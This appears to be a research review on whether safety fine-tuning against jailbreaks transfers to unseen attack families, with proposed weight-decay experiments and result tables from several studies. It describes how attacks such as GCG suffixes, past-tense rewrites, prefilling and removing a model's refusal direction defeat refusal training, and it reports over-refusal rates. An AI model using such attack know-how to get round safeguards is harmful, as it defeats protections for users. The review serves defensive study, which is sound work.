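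Choosing the weight decay coefficient λ by validating on the training attack families keeps the held-out attacks out of tuning, but it can't favour a value that makes the model recognise harm instead of templates. AttentionSwitch tuned its settings on 30 harmless prompts and 30 harmful ones from the three seen families, so it couldn't select settings for how well they transfer to unseen attacks.

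A separate validation family solves both problems by letting the researcher choose a λ that helps on one unseen attack, then check that choice on a different one. Using two or three validation families would be safer, since what works against one family may not work against others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack family to a detector's reference data, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

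Choosing λ also requires a limit on over-refusal. Otherwise, the λ with the lowest validation ASR may be so large that it damages the model.

### An experiment on weight decay and transfer

The missing experiment would vary the weight decay, the held-out family, the number of training families and the random seed, and test every combination. Useful amounts of decay follow from the product ηλT (learning rate times decay coefficient times number of steps). For runs of 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the values would be:

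| ηλT | Weight left after decay alone | λ for full fine-tuning, η = 0.00001 | λ for LoRA, η = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 5 |

For LoRA, the second column applies to each of the two trained factors. Even the weakest decay in the table is ten times the usual amount for full fine-tuning, and the strongest is probably practical only with LoRA.

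With eight attack families, one could go to the test and one to validation, leaving six for training. The experiment could then compare training on two, four and six families, with the total number of prompts fixed. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that training on more kinds of jailbreak improved resistance to unseen ones, but the broader dataset also had more examples, so the benefit may not have come from variety alone.

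Each combination needs several seeds. Qi and colleagues repeated an attack that fine-tunes a protected model to remove its safeguards, changing only the random order of the data. At two of the learning rates they tried, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one that had never had the protection. Tehabsim and colleagues ran a published detector with about 50 seeds on each of four models. The seed in the released code ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. Three seeds is probably a reasonable minimum. More seeds can't replace more families, so the analysis should average over seeds before comparing families.

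The experiment needs 288 fine-tuned models to cover every combination of four amounts of weight decay, eight test families, three numbers of training families and three seeds. Han and colleagues trained 216 models in their experiment on reasoning, so this is a realistic size. Adding a second base model would double the number of models, but would also show whether the result depends on one model's pretraining.

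Early stopping is the natural alternative to compare with weight decay because it takes almost no extra work. The researcher would save four checkpoints from each run without decay and pick the one with the lowest ASR on the validation family, under the same limit on over-refusal. With four checkpoints and four values of λ, both methods have the same number of chances to get a low ASR by luck. Because the learning rate is constant, a checkpoint after 250 steps is the same as a complete run of 250 steps.

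The main outcome should be the ASR on the held-out family rather than the transfer gap, because weight decay could shrink the gap just by making the model more vulnerable to seen attacks. If a weight decay λ raised the seen ASR from 5% to 15% and left the unseen ASR at 25%, the gap would halve without any benefit.

A clear negative result would also be useful. If the interval for the improvement on held-out attack families ran from −2 to 2 points, even at the strongest weight decay that left the model's other abilities intact, developers would have good reason to try other methods of improving transfer.

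## Experiments that train on some attacks and test on others

Several studies have trained a defence on some attacks and tested it on others. They show how well defences usually transfer to attacks they were not trained on, and which changes to training improve transfer. They vary the training data or objective but not weight decay, so they cannot show whether weight decay helps.

### Adding attack families one at a time

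Using Mistral 7B, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, trained a defence called AlphaSteer on one attack family, then on two, three and six. AlphaSteer adds a learned correction to the model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt, and does not fine-tune the model. The researchers scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for how specific and harmful they were.

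The first family was GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which generate long templates automatically, came next. The last three were PAIR, TAP and a few-shot attack. PAIR and TAP use another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, and the few-shot attack uses a language model to write new attack prompts from a few examples.

| Families in training | Average score on those families | Average score on all unseen families | Average score on PAIR, TAP and few-shot |
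|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 5.0 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 4.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| All six | 5.9 | – | 7.2 |

Each attack family became nearly harmless once the training set included it. AutoDAN's score fell from 35.8 to 1.9, and GPTFuzz's from 24.4 to 4.2. The average on unseen families hardly changed, but it covers five families, then four, then three. The last column gives a fairer comparison because it follows the same three families throughout. The score in that column fell by only 2.0 points when AutoDAN was added to training and 1.2 points when GPTFuzz was added, then by 22 points when those three families were added.

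Training AlphaSteer on GCG alone removed almost half of the harm on the five attack families left out of training, where the undefended model averaged 59.0. The transfer ratio was about 0.5. AlphaSteer therefore transferred fairly well from the first family and gained little from the next two, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it mostly memorises corrections for the attacks it has seen.

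The experiment has no run trained only on plain harmful requests, so the initial drop could come from the GCG suffixes or from the requests they were attached to. It also used only one model and one order of attack families.

### Changes of wording that defeat refusal training

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* describes an experiment closer to ordinary safety fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for three passes over 1,000 harmful requests that broke off in mid-sentence. Each ended with one of three cues: a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example, or a phrase that introduces a method. The test used different requests and nine kinds of cue phrase, seven of them unseen in training. The fine-tuned model became more vulnerable to most unseen kinds of unfinished prompt.

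Training clearly helped against the method phrase, but the example phrase stayed near its baseline despite being in the training data. The researchers suggest that the method phrase was distinctive enough to become a shortcut, while the example phrase is too common in harmless text to be a useful signal. Among the unseen cues, only the one announcing a numbered step improved. According to the main text, the model became more vulnerable to most of the others, but a figure caption describes the changes as marginal, with several for the worse. The paper's automatic judge also counted many more successes than people did (63.3% against 47.1% on one cue), so small changes may not be meaningful. It is safer to conclude that training did not help against the other unseen cues than that it did harm.

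The fine-tuned model improved more on complete harmful requests than on the incomplete ones it had trained on, so it must have learned something besides the cues. The same training made Qwen3 4B more vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in style, since that model tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing it.

The paper lists 5% dropout but no weight decay in its training settings. Even with λ = 0.1, about 190 steps at its learning rate of 0.0002 would shrink each LoRA factor by at most 0.4%, so the result applies to training with almost no effective decay.

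In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a similar weakness in commercial models. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. With 20 rewrites per request, at least one worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o for 88% of requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. A single rewrite was enough for 57%. Future-tense rewrites were less effective, working for 61% of requests on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they worked for 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense.

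GCG suffixes optimised on a different model worked for 47% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, past-tense rewrites worked for 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's much greater resistance to the known attack did not extend to the unfamiliar one. One would expect this if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on GCG suffixes, though its training data is not public. Past-tense rewrites also worked for 98% of requests against R2D2, an open model adversarially trained against GCG.

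Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied how many harmless conversations they mixed into the training data.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Harmless conversations (approximate) | ASR with 20 past-tense rewrites | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
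| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A developer can easily fix the past-tense weakness after discovering it, though the model then refuses somewhat more harmless requests. The experiment held out requests, not attack families, so it measures the request gap. Its over-refusal test used borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. It did not include ordinary history questions, which a model would also refuse if it had learned to refuse anything in the past tense.

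### Adversarial training on optimised suffixes

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied transfer across suffix lengths, which are easy to measure. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but generating them during training takes a lot of compute.

They first analysed a one-layer linear transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M extra examples and perturbs them, with M_train of them in training and M_test in the test. After adversarial training, the model's error under attack is at most of the order

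d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the dimension of each example and N is the number of clean examples. The last term stays constant if M_test grows fourfold while M_train doubles. Training on suffixes of length 20 should therefore give about as much protection at length 120 as training at length 10 gives at length 30. This is an upper bound for a very simple model, so it can only suggest what to expect from a chatbot.

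Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, using GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them on 100 requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The correlation between GCG's ASR and √M_test / M_train, where M is the suffix length in tokens, was above 0.7 in every model. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the ASR by at least 30%, even against 120-token suffixes.

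Transfer to four other suffix attacks was uneven. Two almost never worked after training. For the other two, the relationship with length held in only some models. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones. In the models where the relationship did not hold, the ASR still stayed at or below 50%.

They also tried two attacks that use no suffix at all, on two of the models. DeepInception hides the request inside layers of fiction.

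| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This transfer is much better than what AlphaSteer achieved by adding families. Training on meaningless strings stopped an attack written in fluent prose. Against PAIR, the shortest suffixes gave most of the benefit and longer ones added nothing. Kang and colleagues similarly found that strengthening the training attacks on image classifiers eventually stopped helping against other kinds of attack. Their classifiers then got worse, but with only 100 requests, the rise on Vicuna from 42% to 55% could easily be chance.

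Fu and colleagues did not train a model on the same harmful requests without suffixes, so the requests alone might account for part of the improvement. They also did not measure over-refusal, although they did measure the general quality of the models' answers, which fell. So an ASR of exactly zero on DeepInception could mean either that the models recognised the harm or that they refused any elaborate fiction.

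### Training with no jailbreaks at all

Training on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, is the purest test of transfer because every jailbreak is then unseen. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 1,000 ordinary conversations. They compared refusal training with several forms of unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely instead of only making refusals more likely.

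Their own version, Safe Unlearning, adds up three losses:

L = α · L_h + γ · L_r + L_g

L_r is the usual loss for producing a refusal, and L_g is the loss for producing helpful answers in ordinary conversations. The new part acts on a harmful answer y to a request x:

L_h = −log σ(−β · log(P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)))

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the harmful answer, P₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as P drops relative to P₀. Its gradient shrinks once P has fallen far enough, which limits the damage training can do.

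The results below are ASRs on 100 requests that were not in the training data. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Attack | Mistral: no defence | Mistral: refusal training | Mistral: Safe Unlearning | Llama: no defence | Llama: refusal training | Llama: Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 67% | 34% | 1% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
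| Ten handwritten templates | 74% | 27% | 2% | 68% | 54% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 77% | 4% | 91% | 78% | 1% |
| GCG | 87% | 84% | 5% | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| PAIR | 73% | 65% | 26% | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Prefilling | 92% | 85% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Refusal training transferred well to handwritten templates on Mistral but much less on Llama, and it had little effect on GCG or prefilling in either model. Safe Unlearning used the same requests and conversations and sharply reduced the success of every attack. The undefended models were also trained on the ordinary conversations, so the comparison accounts for any safety lost through that training.

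On plain requests, refusal training left Mistral with an ASR of 25% on the training requests and 34% on new ones, and Llama with 16% and 17%. The request gaps are therefore 9 points and 1 point, and with 100 requests in each set, even the 9-point gap could be due to chance. If weight decay mainly reduces the request gap, there was very little for it to reduce here, while AutoDAN still succeeded more than three quarters of the time.

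Over-refusal varied by model and method. On harmless questions with alarming words, Safe Unlearning raised Mistral's refusal rate from 2.8% to 7.2%, but Llama's from 4.0% to 29.6%. With Circuit Breaker, another unlearning method, Llama's rate was only 5.2%, and no attack worked on more than 7% of new requests. Good transfer therefore doesn't require heavy over-refusal, at least on this test. However, Circuit Breaker often answers harmful requests with gibberish, which counts as safe.

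PAIR remained the most effective attack against Safe Unlearning. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the failures were open-ended requests, such as a request for a persuasive article supporting a hateful claim. Such an article can be written in many ways, and suppressing some versions does not suppress the rest. Instructions for a particular crime, by contrast, tend to share steps and phrases. In tests on a wider range of harms, the defence was also weaker where the harm was implicit or depended on a policy.

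*AttentionSwitch* trained models on plain requests, without unlearning, and the training transferred well to attacks. The trained models rejected about 96% of attacks on average, compared with 71.2% for the undefended models. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and GCG attacks to the training data made almost no difference.

PAIR is more informative than that average, because most of the unseen attacks in the average are suffix searches. The researchers first trained on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, then ran PAIR against the defended models so that the attacking model could react to the defence.

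| Model | PAIR attacks rejected: no defence | PAIR attacks rejected: AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 37.9% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 47.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.9% | 89.4% |

Transfer to the held-out attacks was real in four of the models but slight in Llama, whose 7-point gain is not much larger than sampling error. This test is also harder than the main one, which used a fixed set of attack prompts.

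Whether an attack family was in the training set is a poor guide to how well a defence will work against it. After training on all three kinds of harmful prompt, OpenChat rejected 74% of handwritten jailbreaks, a family it had trained on, but 82% to 97% of each of the six unseen attacks. Handwritten jailbreaks vary more than GCG suffixes, so five examples probably covered less of the family.

Chen and colleagues built their own defence to need no jailbreaks either. It starts from the activations h of a harmful request that the model refuses and simulates a jailbreak by adding a direction v with strength R:

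h′ = h + R · v

Training alternates between two steps. The first step searches for directions that strongly change the model's later activations and that the current defence corrects badly. The second updates the defence so that it steers those activations back towards refusal and leaves harmless ones alone. On Mistral, this reduced the average harmfulness score from 59.7 to 5.3, slightly better than AlphaSteer's score with all six families in training. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 1.7% to 20.7%. The true increase may be larger, because 500 of the training examples came from the benchmark used for this test.

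### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that fails on an unseen attack may be unable to recognise the harm, or it may be able to but do so unreliably. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) tests this by sampling many answers to each jailbreak from a refusal-trained model and keeping the safest. Safety improved considerably as the number of samples grew, which the paper takes as evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge but that refusal training does not bring it out consistently.

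This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that refused at random 40% of the time would refuse at least once in eight answers 98% of the time. Repeated sampling is convincing only if the model refuses harmful requests inside a jailbreak more often than harmless ones inside the same jailbreak.

The paper's remedy is to train the model to reason about each request, following written guidelines, before it answers. It reports that this works better on unseen attacks than training on direct refusals. This is plausible, since the reasoning has to describe the request and a bare refusal doesn't. But reasoning alone didn't solve the problem in 2024, when past-tense rewrites worked for 78% of requests against OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to consider usage policies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the model's reasoning often mentioned the possible harm,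 but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. Many of these answers were too vague to be much use to an attacker.

### What the experiments held out

The studies differ too much in design for their ASRs to be comparable.

| Study | Attacks in training | Held out | Models | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AlphaSteer | One to three families | Three to five families | Mistral 7B | 1.7% to 25.6%, with all six families in training |
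| *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks* | Three cues | Seven cues, new requests | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B | Not reported after fine-tuning |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Past tense | New requests only | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% to between 6% and 61% |
| Fu and colleagues | One suffix attack | Four suffix attacks, two others | Five models, two for the non-suffix attacks | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, Safe Unlearning | None | Templates and four other attacks, new requests | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% to 7.2%, and 4.0% to 29.6% |
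| *AttentionSwitch* | Two kinds of jailbreak, plus plain requests | Six attacks, new requests | Five models, 7 to 27 billion parameters | 8.6% to 10.1% on average |

None of these over-refusal tests put harmless requests inside the held-out attacks, so the good results could mean that the models recognise harm or that they have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for AttentionSwitch and for Circuit Breaker on Llama, where refusals of harmless questions about alarming subjects barely rose. But those questions contain no jailbreak templates, and on Mistral, Circuit Breaker raised such refusals from 2.8% to 10%.

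The choice of base model matters about as much as the defence. In the AttentionSwitch experiments, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same 30 examples, covering all three kinds of harmful prompt, raised Gemma 3's rejection rate from 86% to 100%. Gemma still gave helpful answers to 96% of ordinary prompts, but it refused 23% of harmless questions that sound alarming, up from 3%. The same fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1's rejection rate from 87% to 79% and cut its score on a general knowledge test to about the level of guessing.

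### Does transfer depend on attention to harm?

A natural explanation for the mixed results is that a defence transfers when harm is the only useful cue in its training. This fits the contrast between unfinished prompts and optimised suffixes. The unfinished prompts used three fixed cues for 1,000 requests, so a cue was easy to learn. GCG finds new suffixes during training, so no particular string stays useful for long. In the two-weight model from the theory section, each suffix acts as another template, and having many templates favours the weight on harm. The model could still have learned to detect gibberish in general, but that would not have helped it against DeepInception.

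The results of training on plain harmful requests are harder to explain this way. These requests contain no template, so refusal training on them should transfer well, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues it mostly didn't. One possible reason is that plain requests share other features that models can learn as shortcuts, even when the training set contains no jailbreaks. Xue and colleagues found that models learn to refuse in response to harmless parts of the wording, and the past-tense attack works by changing the form of a request while keeping its subject.

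Only the training objective changed between refusal training and Safe Unlearning, so comparing them suggests a better version of the explanation, that a defence transfers when its training targets something the attacker has to keep. An attacker can alter almost anything about a request but still needs a harmful answer. Unlearning trains directly against that answer, which stays much the same whichever jailbreak produced it.

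AttentionSwitch fits this pattern less well. It trains only on refusals and helpful answers, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and still transfers. It has only about 10,000 trainable parameters in models with billions, and it can only rescale existing attention heads. This restricts training much more tightly than any usual amount of weight decay, and in a different way, because it limits which solutions training can reach, whereas decay only penalises large weights. If the restriction explains the good transfer, that would be evidence that regularisation in a broad sense can help. Nobody has tested this by giving LoRA an equally small number of parameters and training it on the same data.

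### More kinds of attack in training

Fu and colleagues recommend training on several kinds of attack, which is developers' usual remedy. The direct evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Adding two attack families to AlphaSteer's training lowered the average on the same three unseen families by 3.2 points out of 32.8. In AttentionSwitch, adding two kinds of jailbreak to plain requests raised the average by 0.14 points, while using four times as many examples of the same three kinds of prompt raised it by about 2.5 points, to 99.05%. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reported a benefit from variety, but its more varied dataset was also larger.

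These experiments trained on at most three attack families before the test. The two-weight model predicts slow progress at that stage and most of the benefit only after dozens of unrelated templates. Training on a much wider variety of attacks could therefore still work well, and a developer with thousands of jailbreaks from real users may get better results than these studies suggest.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that another kind of variety helps. In one version of their defence, the search looked only for activations that made the model begin its answer by agreeing. The simulated jailbreaks then resembled fewer of the real attack families, and the harmfulness score on Llama 3 stayed higher than with the unrestricted search. But the two versions also differed in what the search was optimising, so variety may not fully explain the difference in scores.

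A slightly different suffix attack adds as much to a count of attack families as a completely different strategy does. Distance from the training examples would be a better measure, and Li and colleagues found that it predicted how far emergent misalignment spread. Paul Wang's 2026 work also starts from this distance, but it seems so far to be a design without published results. For jailbreaks, a test based on distance could show whether training on a new family helps because it adds variety or because the family happens to be close to the held-out attack.

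### A regulariser that was varied

One comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the question about regularisation than anything else here. Besides refusal training and unlearning, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and teaches the model to prefer the refusal y_s to the harmful answer y_h. The loss is

L = −log σ(β · D)

D = log(P(y_s|x) / P₀(y_s|x)) − log(P(y_h|x) / P₀(y_h|x))

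D measures how much wider the gap between the two answers is than it was in the original model. A larger constant β means stronger regularisation, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. With β = 1, the gradient has almost vanished by the time D reaches 5, so further training changes the model very little. With β = 0.1, the model keeps changing until D is around 50.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model with a large β and a small one, again without any jailbreaks, and tested both on new requests.

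| Test | Mistral: large β | Mistral: small β | Llama: large β | Llama: small β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, ASR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten templates, ASR | 7.7% | 0.4% | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| AutoDAN, ASR | 19% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| GCG, ASR | 28% | 1% | 34% | 2% |
| PAIR, ASR | 41% | 25% | 48% | 14% |
| Over-refusal | 17.6% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 35.6% |

Less regularisation gave better results on every unseen attack. In the small experiment on conceptual fusion, weakening the penalty also improved refusal on a template that was absent from training. Some of the gain probably comes from the models refusing more in general, especially Llama, whose over-refusal quadrupled. The rest is consistent with the explanation based on harmful answers, because a small β lets training lower the probability of those answers much further.

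Weight decay does not necessarily hurt transfer as β does. β restrains changes in the model's answers, including the change that makes unlearning work. Weight decay on a LoRA fine-tune pulls the model back towards its original weights, so a strong setting could have a similar effect, but ordinary settings are far too weak for that.

The first row of the table shows how a developer could choose the wrong setting. Plain requests are the only kind of harmful prompt in the training data, and both values of β stop all of them, including new ones. Since both values look equally safe on these prompts, a developer would reasonably choose the large β for its lower over-refusal. On Llama, that choice would let GCG succeed 34% of the time instead of 2%. A weight decay sweep validated only on the training attacks could lead to the same mistake.

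## What changes inside a model when it learns to refuse

Attack success rates show whether a defence transfers, but not why. To find out whether a model has learned to recognise harm or attack templates, researchers examine its weights and the activations they produce, which are the numbers computed at each layer as the model processes a prompt.

### Reading activations and weights

The most common measurement compares average activations at one layer, usually at the end of the prompt:

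r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Researchers can remove the refusal direction, r, from a model's activations, or add more of it, and see whether refusals change. They can also subtract the model's weights before safety fine-tuning from its weights afterward and check which prompts the difference affects.

The refusal direction r depends on the prompts used to compute it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, 2024) took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so r may reflect all three. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) matched their prompts more closely by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one in mostly the same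 words.

Removing a direction from a model's activations can show that the model uses a signal, but not what the signal represents. To help find out, researchers could put harmless requests inside the training templates, as in tests of refusals. If fine-tuning moved the activations of these requests towards those of harmful requests, the model would probably have learned to recognize the template. Held-out attacks would still be necessary, because the model could have learned to recognize both the template and the harm.

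### A small change that jailbreaks avoid

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) gave a detailed account of this kind, based on small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combined a task with some text to perform it on, and only the combination made a prompt unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety fine-tuning then taught the models to answer unsafe prompts with a single null token. Because the researchers had written the language, they could build attacks with a known relation to the training data. One attack used task words that were absent from the safety data but specified the same tasks as words in it.

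After fine-tuning, the activations formed two clusters, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. The clusters were further apart with the stronger training methods and, for one method, with a higher learning rate. The change in the weights was small and had a clear effect on unsafe prompts but almost none on safe ones.

Jailbreaks worked by avoiding this change. Against one fine-tuned model, the strongest jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. The stronger the attack, the more its activations resembled those of safe prompts, and the new component hardly responded to the strongest ones. The resemblance is a little less informative because the researchers analysed only successful attacks, and a model's activations for a prompt it answers normally would be expected to look like those for other prompts it answers. The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2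 and Llama 3, but there they compared pretrained models with chat models, which differ in much more than safety training.

One of their experiments bears on weight decay. They scaled the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights:

W = W_before + α · (W_after − W_before)

Setting α above 1 made the model from ordinary supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe prompts. Weight decay on a LoRA fine-tune instead shrinks the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, so strong decay could weaken a useful harm detector along with any shortcuts. The comparison is rough because training can compensate for decay, whereas the researchers rescaled the weights after training.

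### R2D2 from step to step

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tracked a model during R2D2, a form of adversarial training. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful prompts (180 in this study) and uses GCG at every step to strengthen a few of them against the current model. It trains the model to refuse these prompts and to continue ordinary conversations.

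The researchers trained Mistral 7B with LoRA for 500 steps. They attacked several checkpoints with one fixed set of GCG prompts, then generated new attacks against three of those checkpoints.

| Test | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed GCG prompts | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| ASR, new GCG prompts | 0% | – | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| ASR, new AutoDAN prompts | 0% | – | 15.8% | 27.0% |
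| Refusal of harmless XSTest questions | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless requests answered at least partly helpfully | 0% | – | 63.3% | 86.7% |

At step 50 the model was safe because it refused everything. It later became useful again, and the attacks began to work again. Even so, at step 500 the fixed prompts succeeded less than half as often as they did on a copy fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations, where they succeeded 57.8% of the time. That copy had no refusal examples, so the comparison can't show whether R2D2 was better than plain refusal training.

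A developer who stopped at the lowest attack success rate (ASR) would choose step 50 or 100 and get a useless model. A developer who first required an over-refusal rate below 25% would have to choose step 500, where new GCG prompts worked 61.3% of the time. None of these checkpoints is both safe and useful. Early stopping worked much better in image classifiers, where robustness got worse while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The early R2D2 model had never learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the later rise in ASR is not good evidence of overfitting.

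The fixed prompts also made the model look safer than it was. At step 250, the attack success rate was 3.5% on those prompts and 41.5% on new ones from the same attack family. Part of this difference arises because GCG optimised the new prompts against that checkpoint, so it isn't a transfer gap. But a developer who used a fixed set of attacks to decide when to stop training would have missed the model's vulnerability to new ones.

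Lan and colleagues searched each checkpoint for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. It was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and in the first layer at steps 250 and 500. The refusal signal did not spread over more dimensions. The amount of internal change also did not predict robustness, since the directions rotated by up to 43 degrees under R2D2 but by 53 degrees in the less robust comparison model. This is a reason to doubt that limiting how far training moves a model will by itself control how well the model resists attacks, though Lan and colleagues measured rotation in the activations and not distance in the weights.

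At step 500, removing a three-dimensional part of the activations cut the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 25% to zero, but raised refusals of XSTest questions from 22.8% to 96.8%. The same few dimensions seem to affect both kinds of refusal. The study covers one model and one random seed, so the exact layers and steps may not carry over to other models or seeds.

### Training against the suppressed signal

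Different jailbreaks may change a model's activations in similar ways. Ball and colleagues measured how various types of jailbreak changed the activations of four chat models. They then subtracted the average change for one type while the model processed successful jailbreaks of all types. The attack success rate on these prompts fell from 100% to below 14% on average, whichever type the change came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 57–71%. Effective jailbreaks usually weakened the model's internal representation of a prompt's harmfulness, but the size of the reduction did not clearly predict success.

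Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of attack shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the activations' component along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

If attacks suppress a common signal, a developer can train against the suppression without naming any attack. Yu and colleagues do this in refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT). In some of the training passes on harmful requests, they remove the refusal direction and still require a refusal:

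h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is the activation and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The model has to learn other signs of harm. Training changes the model, so the researchers recalculate the direction every four steps.

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. In the last row, the attacker removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, which requires access to the weights.

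| Attack | Mistral 7B: no defence | Mistral: refusal training | Mistral: ReFAT | Llama 3 8B: no defence | Llama: refusal training | Llama: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 77.4% | 50.1% | 28.5% | 2.07% | 1.45% | 0.85% |
| Handwritten templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 7.13% | 7.22% | 5.54% |
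| Direction removed | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |

This is good evidence of transfer, since none of these attacks was in the training data and the two methods differ only in the removal step. Over-refusal doesn't explain the gain on Mistral, because both versions answered 88.4% of the harmless XSTest questions. However, the training set included 150 other XSTest questions, which makes that test easier. The test questions also contain no jailbreak templates. Yu and colleagues chose their settings using small parts of HarmBench, which supplied half of the test requests.

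Some of the GCG prompts that still worked against ReFAT made the model switch to another language or an informal dialect of English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to calculating the refusal direction from instructions in standard English. So although ReFAT doesn't need a list of attacks, it does need prompts that cover the ways people might phrase a request.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does not assume a particular direction. It looks for whatever small change to the activations does the most damage, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for the change δ that makes a harmful answer most likely:

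δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(h + δ, harmful answer)

Training then adjusts the weights to lower L(h + δ*, refusal). This resembles the min-max training of image classifiers, except that the perturbations are inside the network instead of in the pixels. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers combined LAT with similar perturbations of the input embeddings and averaged their results over three seeds.

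| Attack | No defence | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

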